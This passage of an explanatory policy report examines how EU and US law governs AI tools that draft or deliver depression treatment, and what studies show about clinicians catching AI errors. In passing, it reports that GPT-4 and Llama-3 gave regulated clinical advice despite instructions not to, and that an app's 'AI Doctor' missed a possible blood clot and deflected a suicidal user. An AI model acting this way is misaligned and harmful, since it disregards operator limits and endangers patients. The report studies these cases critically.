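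"High-risk" therefore means different things in the two laws. A device in the second-lowest MDR class can be a high-risk AI system, but that status does not raise its MDR class (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2026). MDCG 2025-6 is joint guidance on the two laws from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the board of national representatives that advises on the AI Act. The European Commission announced the guidance in June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025).

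A product's MDR class does, however, affect its status under the AI Act. If the proposed revision of Rule 11 moved some patient apps down to class I, they would generally stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), and their providers would no longer have to design them for human oversight.

The July 2026 changes also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It no longer covers AI that only assists users or improves efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, this gives makers room to exclude purely ancillary features. A tool that schedules appointments inside a larger device might be excluded, for example. The change doesn't help the maker of version B, because its AI is the device itself.

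### What the company must build in

Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the clinic to carry out, or both. Whoever oversees the system must be able to do five things. The right-hand column gives examples of how the company might provide for each in version B, though the Act does not prescribe these designs.

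| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible design for version B |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | State which kinds of patient the tests covered, and flag drafts based on incomplete notes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Tell therapists how often test drafts contained serious errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Link each part of the plan to the patient's notes and the relevant guideline |
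| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Make it as easy to edit, reject or withdraw a plan as to approve one |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Let the clinic switch off drafting without losing access to existing plans |

Article 13 also requires instructions that describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it unsafe. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, which would help a clinic find out later how a bad treatment plan passed review.

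The firm that supplies the language model may hold much of this information. Under Article 25, the company and its supplier must have a written agreement on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. That could help the company tell therapists more about the model's training data. The Act leaves the details to the contract, and a small company may have little bargaining power with a large AI firm.

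Article 14 is more specific than the MDR, especially in naming automation bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not require anyone to read a plan before approving it. The Act has a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators did not require a similar check before treatment.

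The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. A warning may make therapists aware of the bias, but they can still be influenced by it.

The Act does give regulators one way to deal with therapists who approve plans without reading them. Oversight must also address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If the company says that version B drafts plans for therapists to review, approving a plan unread is a predictable misuse. The company must assess that risk and take suitable measures against it, perhaps by requiring the therapist to confirm the diagnosis and any history of self-harm before the approve button works. The FDA's criterion 4 depends more on the maker's intent.

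### What the clinic must do

Article 26 applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use a high-risk system professionally. For version B, the deployer is normally the clinic or hospital that employs the therapist. It must:

- take suitable technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the company's instructions;
- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
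- make sure that any input data it controls, such as therapists' notes and questionnaire scores, are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, inform the company and the authorities and suspend its use;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the company and then to the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

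"Support" and "authority" could be the most important words in this requirement. A clinic that expects a therapist to approve thirty plans in an hour hardly gives the necessary support, and a therapist who must justify every rejection to a manager has limited authority to override the software. However, the Act sets no minimum time for a review and leaves clinics free to organise their own resources.

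A therapist in private practice is also a deployer, because the definition includes individuals who use AI in their work. The therapist would have to assign oversight to someone competent, and in practice would do it themselves.

For an employed therapist, the closest thing to a duty to check each plan comes from the company's instructions. If these require a therapist to review every plan before approving it, the clinic must take steps to see that this happens. If they only advise therapists to "use clinical judgement", the clinic has much less to enforce. The company has some influence over how strict the clinic's duty is, although the notified body can object to vague instructions.

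Some of the Act's other protections do not cover version B because they apply only to high-risk systems in Annex III, a separate list that includes tools for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Deployers of these systems must tell people when one helps to make decisions about them, and some must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Those provisions therefore give a patient no right to know that a language model drafted their treatment plan, though data-protection law or national rules for clinicians may still require the clinic to tell them.

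### What Article 14 can mean for a therapy chatbot

Version C, the therapy chatbot, is harder to fit into these rules because no clinician sees a message before the patient does. Read strictly, Article 14 might rule out this design, because the overseer must be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation", and nobody can override a message that the patient has already read.

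The strict reading, that a person must approve every output, is hard to defend because it would turn the chatbot into a drafting tool for therapists. It would also make little sense of Article 14, which scales oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The biometric rule also suggests that legislators specified prior approval where they wanted it. Still, because oversight scales with autonomy, a chatbot acting alone should need stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring, than version B.

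The company might argue instead that the patient is the overseer, but this argument is weak for an app that treats depression. Article 14 does refer to "natural persons", not clinicians, and a patient can close the app at any time. But an overseer must be able to notice when the system malfunctions, and a patient may not know that a sympathetic reply is bad therapy. A patient who feels hopeless may also be less likely to question a reply that agrees with them.

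More plausibly, a clinician would supervise the treatment as a whole. The clinician could read samples of the conversations, receive an alert when a patient mentions suicide, and pause the chatbot or take over. Oversight must work while the system is in use, so a weekly look at average mood scores would probably not be enough. If the chatbot is available at night, the company needs someone on call or a reliable way to refer patients to a crisis service.

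Article 14 also requires the stop function to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Many machines can do this by switching off, but a chatbot that goes silent while someone is describing a suicide plan has not reached a safe state, so the company would need to design a handover to a person. Alerts can also fail, because they usually depend on software to recognise the danger. If both the chatbot and the alert system miss a veiled reference to suicide, the clinician gets no chance to intervene.

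It may also be unclear who must supervise the chatbot. A patient who uses it for personal treatment is not a deployer, but a clinic that prescribes version C and supervises its use probably is. If the company sells it directly to patients, there may be no clinic for Article 26 to bind. The company is then arguably both maker and deployer, because it runs the service itself, but the Act's definition does not clearly settle this. A notified body could avoid part of the problem by requiring the company to build the supervision into the product.

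### The timetable

None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them on the grounds that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Parliament adopted the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

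The Omnibus moved the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission had proposed a conditional trigger, which the legislators replaced with fixed dates.

Until August 2028, a company can sell version B in the EU under the MDR without meeting Article 14, and a clinic can use it without meeting Article 26. However, Article 4 of the Act already requires both to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus softened it, Article 4 required them to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. A clinic could probably now comply by offering therapists a course on the limits of language models, without showing that they had learned anything from it.

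The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission could more easily use it for risk management, where the two laws overlap heavily, than for human oversight, because the MDR has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14.

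### Should medical devices move to another part of the Act?

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and Articles 14 and 26 do not. Instead, the Act mostly requires the Commission to take its technical requirements into account when making detailed rules under each product law.

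In its March 2026 position on the Omnibus, Parliament tried to move every law in Section A, including those on medical devices, to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, an explainer from the Portuguese research institute Instituto Pedro Nunes. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the two sets of duties in parallel. The final law moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, an outcome MedTech Europe attributes to the Council's position.

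The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Parliament has supported such a move before, so resistance is more likely to come from the Council.

Supporters of the move mainly object to duplicate duties, since both laws require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. Device makers already complain about the duties under device law. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the current device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. A second law with its own standards could add to both, and two authorities might interpret similar requirements differently.

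Supporters also deny that the move would weaken protection. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that Parliament's version kept the high-risk requirements for medical devices and changed only how they would apply. On this view, a notified body would examine human oversight as part of its ordinary assessment of the device.

The AI Act and medical-device law require less duplicate paperwork than they first appear to. The AI Act already lets a company keep a single technical file for both laws, combine the two risk management processes and use its existing quality system. According to OpenRegulatory, the joint guidance also allows this, provided the company fully covers both sets of requirements. The new power to limit overlapping duties should reduce the burden further. The remaining burden is mostly having to follow two laws that may change separately, which could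 still matter to a small company.

Opponents include the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. In September 2026 it warned against using the MDR reform as a pretext for taking medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members have a commercial interest in testing requirements, and MedTech Europe, which supports the move, also has an interest in the outcome. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, argues more broadly that people will not take up these systems unless they trust them to be safe and reliable. If that is right, looser rules might not speed up adoption.

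The effect on oversight would depend on which duties the new device rules replaced. Article 14 would be fairly easy to replace because it is a design requirement for makers. The EU could write the same five abilities into Annex I of the MDR, against which notified bodies already assess usability. Article 26 would be harder to replace because it governs clinics, while the MDR mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. Article 26 is also not one of the technical requirements that the Commission must take into account for products in Section B. After a move, the company might still have to give therapists a way to reject a plan from version B, but no EU rule on high-risk AI would require their clinic to give them the training, authority and support to use it.

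## Do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

Clinicians often miss the software's mistakes. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they followed much of the wrong advice that language models gave them and approved many faulty drafts. In some of these experiments, they still did better with the software than without it, because its advice was usually right. The FDA's criterion 4 and the EU's Article 14 both rely on clinicians to notice a bad recommendation once they have the means to do so.

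### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

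Physicians given unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, a journal digest, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

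The trial was small, and errors in half the cases are far more than a company could tolerate in a real product. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none. Every physician had also taken the course, which may have helped somewhat without preventing the errors.

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) is closer to version B, the plan that a therapist approves. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

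Physicians did better in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment on citations. Each physician answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and could change their own. Physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the assistant was wrong.

### Evidence of benefit

Overall, the assistant's advice helped the same physicians, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

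The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about four years and treat patients without a physician. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge the red pop-up but can disregard it.

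*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. Two raters who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error.

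A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), compared outcomes for 9,347 patients whom 103 clinical officers had treated with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the difference was not statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

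The trial found better treatment plans in the notes, and its reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. Individual patients may well have benefited. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

These results are only partly relevant to version B, because at Penda AI Consult looks for mistakes in clinicians' decisions. In version B the software drafts the plan and the therapist has to find the mistakes. Evidence that software is good at catching clinicians' mistakes doesn't show that therapists would be good at this task.

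*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how clinicians handled bad advice from an earlier version of AI Consult. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked the tool for comments, and judged its advice potentially harmful in 115 (7.8%). The final notes reflected that advice at least partly in 67 of these visits and not at all in 48. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

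The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. An audit of the advice that reviewers had classed as a major safety concern suggests that this is less alarming than it looks. Much of that advice was a matter of judgement, and in most of these cases the tool had failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who "followed" such advice may have just carried on with their own plan. Also, clinicians probably did not spot the problem in all of the other 48 visits, since they made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits overall.

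### What makes a mistake easier to catch?

Experience helps clinicians catch the software's mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

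Less experienced clinicians may also benefit most from the software. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of that improvement. A clinic staffed mainly by newly qualified therapists might therefore find version B especially useful but struggle to supervise it.

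Forming a judgement first gives the clinician something to compare with the advice. General practice trainees in Germany described working this way in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But the physicians in the dermatology experiment also answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the assistant disagreed. No group in that experiment saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much answering first helped. Version B offers this protection only if the therapist chooses the type of therapy before the plan appears, as in the design based on UpDoc.

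The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch the software's mistakes is mixed. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that explanations highlighting areas of an X-ray did not protect clinicians from a deliberately biased diagnostic model. A language model can explain its reasoning in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

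The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, the best result of the four. But it is doubtful that this version helped radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step version's advantage was no longer significant.

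When the first diagnosis on a ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than with the other formats. This weighs against the FDA's preference for lists over single outputs, which is based on concern about automation bias. A psychiatrist using version A, which lists five treatments in ranked order, may likewise take the first. The evidence is thin, because the top diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases, and a radiologist might have made the same mistake without the list. Choosing a treatment may also work differently from making a diagnosis.

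Time should matter, but these experiments did not vary it directly. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still made many errors when the advice was flawed. Review can work well under other conditions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation it also cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician who was at the visit has a great advantage because they can compare the draft with what they remember.

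Careful review can also use up the time the software was meant to save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found AI drafts could add editing work in some cases. If a clinic buys version B to shorten appointments, therapists may feel pressure to approve its plans quickly.

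The experiments provide little evidence about how well clinicians catch rare errors. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and half the advice to one group in Pakistan was wrong. Better models should make fewer mistakes, and a therapist who has approved 200 sound plans in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. People in experiments also know that someone is studying their decisions. For both reasons, therapists might catch a smaller share of errors in everyday practice.

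Alerts can draw clinicians' attention to a rare problem, but too many distract them from it. In early testing at Penda, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, so clinicians faced a series of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda fixed this and later made the software faster. Penda also learned to show alerts before the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, because clinicians found it uncomfortable to change course afterwards.

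Even so, clinicians initially left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then coached its staff and told them how they compared with colleagues, and the rate fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% in the main study period.

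### How many errors reach patients?

The number of errors that get past review is the number of plans, times the share that contain an error, times the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. Suppose a clinic uses version B to draft 1,000 plans and 7.8% contain an error, the rate of harmful advice in the 2024 review of AI Consult. Suppose also that therapists catch 42% of the errors, the share of harmful advice that the Kenyan clinicians did not act on.

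The software then produces 78 harmful plans. Therapists catch about 33 of them, and 45 reach patients. The other rows change one or both assumptions.

| Scenario | Harmful drafts per 1,000 | Share caught | Harmful plans that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78 | 42% | 45 |
| Review as weak as in the patient-message experiment | 78 | 33% | 52 |
| Much better review | 78 | 80% | 16 |
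| Much better software | 10 | 42% | 6 |
| Much better software, careless review | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Good software with careless review lets fewer harmful plans reach patients than the original software with excellent review. Complacency therefore does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a better model. If the error rate fell below 4.5%, fewer harmful plans would reach patients than at the starting point, even if therapists caught none. This comparison assumes the remaining errors are no more serious than the earlier ones, which may be wrong if the model mainly stops making minor mistakes.

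The calculation also shows why review is hard to sustain. At three minutes per plan, reading 1,000 plans takes 50 hours. With the original software, therapists find one harmful plan every hour and a half. With the better software and the same catch rate, they find one every 12 hours. A clinic manager could easily conclude that the reading wastes time, although each of those errors may still be serious.

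A full comparison would include the good plans that therapists make worse and the errors they make without the software. In the Kenyan review, physicians identified safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes. A product that lets 45 harmful plans through could still be an improvement if therapists working alone would have written more than 45.

### Psychiatrists and psychotherapists

Few studies have tested mental health clinicians, and most of those concern medication. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists and trainees a series of notes about an invented patient with depression, each with a treatment recommendation. Some recommendations were wrong, such as reducing the dose of a drug that was working. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from AI and others that it came from a psychiatrist.

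Participants rated correct recommendations lower if they believed AI had produced them, but that belief made no clear difference to their ratings of incorrect ones. Distrust of AI therefore did not clearly make them more critical of bad advice. Participants only gave their opinions of the recommendations and did not choose a treatment themselves.

Maslej and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients while viewing AI recommendations. The psychiatrists rated incorrect recommendations as less useful, yet chose less accurately when shown them, so doubting a recommendation evidently did not prevent it from influencing their choices. This is the closest evidence available on version A, although it predates current language models.

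There is even less research on psychotherapy. There seems to be no published experiment in which therapists reviewed language-model treatment plans that contained deliberate errors. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 systematic review, found 14 studies of decision support, 13 of which used written cases. Many tested the model's recommendations. GPT-4, for example, often recommended suitable antidepressants, but many of its answers also included poor or contraindicated ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) warns psychologists about automation bias but cites a trial of physicians as evidence.

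The closest study of therapists is *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 psychologists and doctors rated replies to invented patients in an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Experienced therapists had written half of the replies, and Llama 3.1, an open model, had written the rest. The clinicians gave the two sets almost the same score for overall quality (4.00 out of 5 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists) and recognised the model's replies as AI 63% of the time. Some commented that the model's replies were polished but generic, and at times too empathetic or not challenging enough.

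Some therapy errors are hard to see, such as failing to challenge a patient. Someone who avoids crowded places out of fear may need encouragement to face them gradually. Advice to take all the time they need is kind and could be right on a given day, but if every reply repeats it, the treatment may reinforce the avoidance. A therapist who approves the replies one at a time may never notice the pattern.

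Several other features of therapy make review difficult. Depression often has more than one acceptable treatment plan, so a plan is harder to check against a reference than a drug dose is. A plan can also be wrong because of what it leaves out, and *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to identify. The consequences of a mistake appear slowly, and a patient who gets worse after six weeks may have done so for unrelated reasons. Because version B works from the therapist's own notes, it may turn the therapist's mistaken view of the patient into a fluent plan that the therapist is inclined to believe.

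Therapists have one advantage over the participants in most of these experiments because they know the patient. A therapist who reads a draft plan straight after a session may notice at once that it omits the bereavement the patient spent the hour discussing. That advantage shrinks if the therapist reviews the plan days later or if a colleague assessed the patient.

### Does required oversight protect patients or shift the blame?

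Suppose version B drafts a plan that overlooks a patient's history of mania, and the therapist signs it. The company can point to its instructions and the clinic to its policy, both of which require a therapist to review every plan. The therapist is likely to get the blame, even if most colleagues would have missed the error.

Critics of required oversight can argue that the rule itself produces this outcome. The company and the clinic decide how the draft looks, how many plans a therapist must review and how long each review can take. The therapist controls little of this but carries the responsibility. If regulators also accept the approval step as a safeguard, the company has less reason to spend money preventing errors. Patients could then get worse software and a check that often fails.

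A second argument is that human review may reduce accuracy, because clinicians overrule good advice as well as bad. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. In the randomised trial in Kenya, experts rated 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

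This second argument is weaker for therapy than for diagnosis. The model in the 2024 trial worked from written cases that already contained the relevant facts, whereas a therapist often knows things that aren't in the notes. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare, dangerous mistakes. In the worked example, even weak review stops a third of the harmful plans, so human review adds some safety as long as it does not replace other safeguards or lead therapists to spoil too many good plans. The concern about blame remains, because stopping a third of the errors helps patients but is a poor basis for holding one person responsible for the rest.

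Defenders of oversight reply that the fault lies in how companies and clinics design it. At Penda, clinicians responded to far more alerts after the company improved the software and coached its staff, which supports this view. Results in the radiology experiment differed between formats, which also suggests that the same clinician may be more or less careful depending on what is on the screen. Bitterman, a researcher whom TechTarget interviewed about AI-drafted messages, calls a human in the loop essential but "not a single solution", and says clinics also need to monitor the models and train their staff.

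But Penda measured success by how often clinicians resolved red alerts, which usually meant doing what the software suggested. Experts rated 4.2% of the alerts they reviewed in the later trial as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Coaching that makes clinicians respond to more alerts could also make them follow more of the bad ones, and neither Kenyan study tested whether it did. Better design can evidently make people pay more attention to software, but there is much less evidence that it helps them notice when the software is wrong.

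With this reply, the defenders also concede much of the complaint about blame. If detection depends on design, the company and the clinic share responsibility for the errors that therapists miss. Suppose the company tested version B with deliberately faulty drafts, and two-thirds of therapists missed the history of mania. The company would then struggle to blame the same mistake in a clinic on one therapist's carelessness.

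## When does a general-purpose or wellness chatbot become a medical device?

A chatbot is a medical device if the evidence shows that its maker intends people to use it to diagnose or treat a disease. The ability to discuss depression is not enough on its own. Version D of the depression tool, the chatbot sold as stress support, may therefore fall outside device law even though it runs on the same code as version C.

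### How much a disclaimer counts

In the United States, a statement such as "this is not medical advice" is only part of the evidence of intended use, and it carries little weight if the product's design and advertising contradict it.

The EU's MDR relies more than the American test on what the maker says in the label, instructions and promotional material. According to *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026), makers can use disclaimers and product descriptions to argue that their software has no medical purpose. A chatbot that behaves like a therapist, but whose maker makes no medical claims, is therefore more likely, at least in principle, to count as a medical device under the American test.

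A disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim the company makes elsewhere. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined a blood-pressure app with more than 5 million estimated downloads. Its "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4 and offered five personas, each labelled an expert in a medical field. When users first opened the app, it displayed a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice, but the AI Doctor then suggested diagnoses and treatment plans. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app is a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose.

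They also tested it with three invented patients. One reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the AI Doctor suggested jet lag without mentioning a possible blood clot in the lung. Another had lost a sister to cancer, carried the same gene and wrote, "I am not sure I can go on." The AI Doctor answered that it could not provide medical advice and recommended a health professional. The physicians who assessed this reply found that it failed to address the user's mental health.

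### ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their makers offer them for almost everything. Under EU law, a general AI tool becomes a medical device if its maker intends it to derive diagnoses or treatment recommendations from patient data. It does not become one merely because it is suitable for medical use or somebody else uses it that way, as *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* describes how companies disclaim medical advice in their terms of service while consumers use the same assistants for diagnosis and treatment.

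OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, so it knows about this use. Under US rules, a maker's knowledge of a use does not by itself create a new intended use, but this may not protect OpenAI because the rule covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted. The FDA could probably treat known use as evidence of intent, but the evidence would be fairly weak for a product that also writes code and plans holidays.

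In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States. It uses the same model as ChatGPT, but people can connect their medical records and health apps to get answers based on their own history. OpenAI evaluates it with criteria that physicians helped write. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik note similar initiatives at Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's Fitbit.

Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device, because its intended use includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people to care. OpenAI does not present it as one, and they want the FDA to intervene. Their case is stronger than it would be against ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built ChatGPT Health specifically for personal health. The US exclusion for clinicians' decision support does not apply, because the product's users are patients.

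Still, explaining a blood test or helping someone prepare for an appointment is not necessarily diagnosis. Whether the product is a medical device depends largely on how OpenAI promotes it and how it responds when a user with connected records asks which antidepressant to take. If it picks one, it becomes hard to argue that it only provides information.

As of June 2026 OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT Health in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik take this as a sign that companies expect trouble with regulators there. That is plausible, but data-protection law could explain the decision just as well as device law.

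### Do general models give device-like advice?

Gary Weissman and two colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025 that tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates, even after being told not to. Weissman describes the experiment in *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

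The researchers wrote prompts in which a clinician described a patient, asked for advice and then asked again as the patient's condition changed. They based the instructions on the FDA's guidance and included one or several examples of answers that would keep the software outside device law. They ran every combination five times.

Both models gave device-like advice in many clinical settings, most often in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes training.

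The study used the FDA's 2022 position, but most of the emergency advice would still fall outside the exclusion after the 2026 changes, because time-critical recommendations still generally fail criterion 4. The experiment showed that a company selling such a model to clinicians could not rely on a prompt to keep it within the exclusion, but it did not show that GPT-4 was legally a device.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models. The closest study is *Curbside Chatbots*, a much larger audit of mental health advice by Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026). They gave 41 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, 19 written cases on topics such as depression, insomnia and ordinary grief. Each case had three versions, one each from a clinician, a caregiver and the person affected. They asked five questions per case and ran each three times, collecting 35,055 answers. They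 neither told the models to avoid device-like advice nor scored the answers against the FDA's criteria.

The models readily named specific treatments, but they told patients less than they told clinicians. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what they would recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked about medication, the models suggested it in 79% of answers. They still rarely gave patients and caregivers a dose, including one in 4 of 265 mentions of the drug, compared with 70 of 240 for clinicians.

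The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. An automated judge produced these figures. In a test sample, it found such advice in 85% of answers, while human coders found it in 74%. The models stated that they were not doctors or not qualified to give medical advice in only 11% of all answers. Twenty-one models did so in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) had already reported a decline in such warnings.

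Flathers and colleagues accessed the models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the instructions that a consumer app adds, so an app may behave differently. But if models differ this much in how often they print a disclaimer, the presence of one is very weak evidence of what that model advises.

### Should output or purpose decide?

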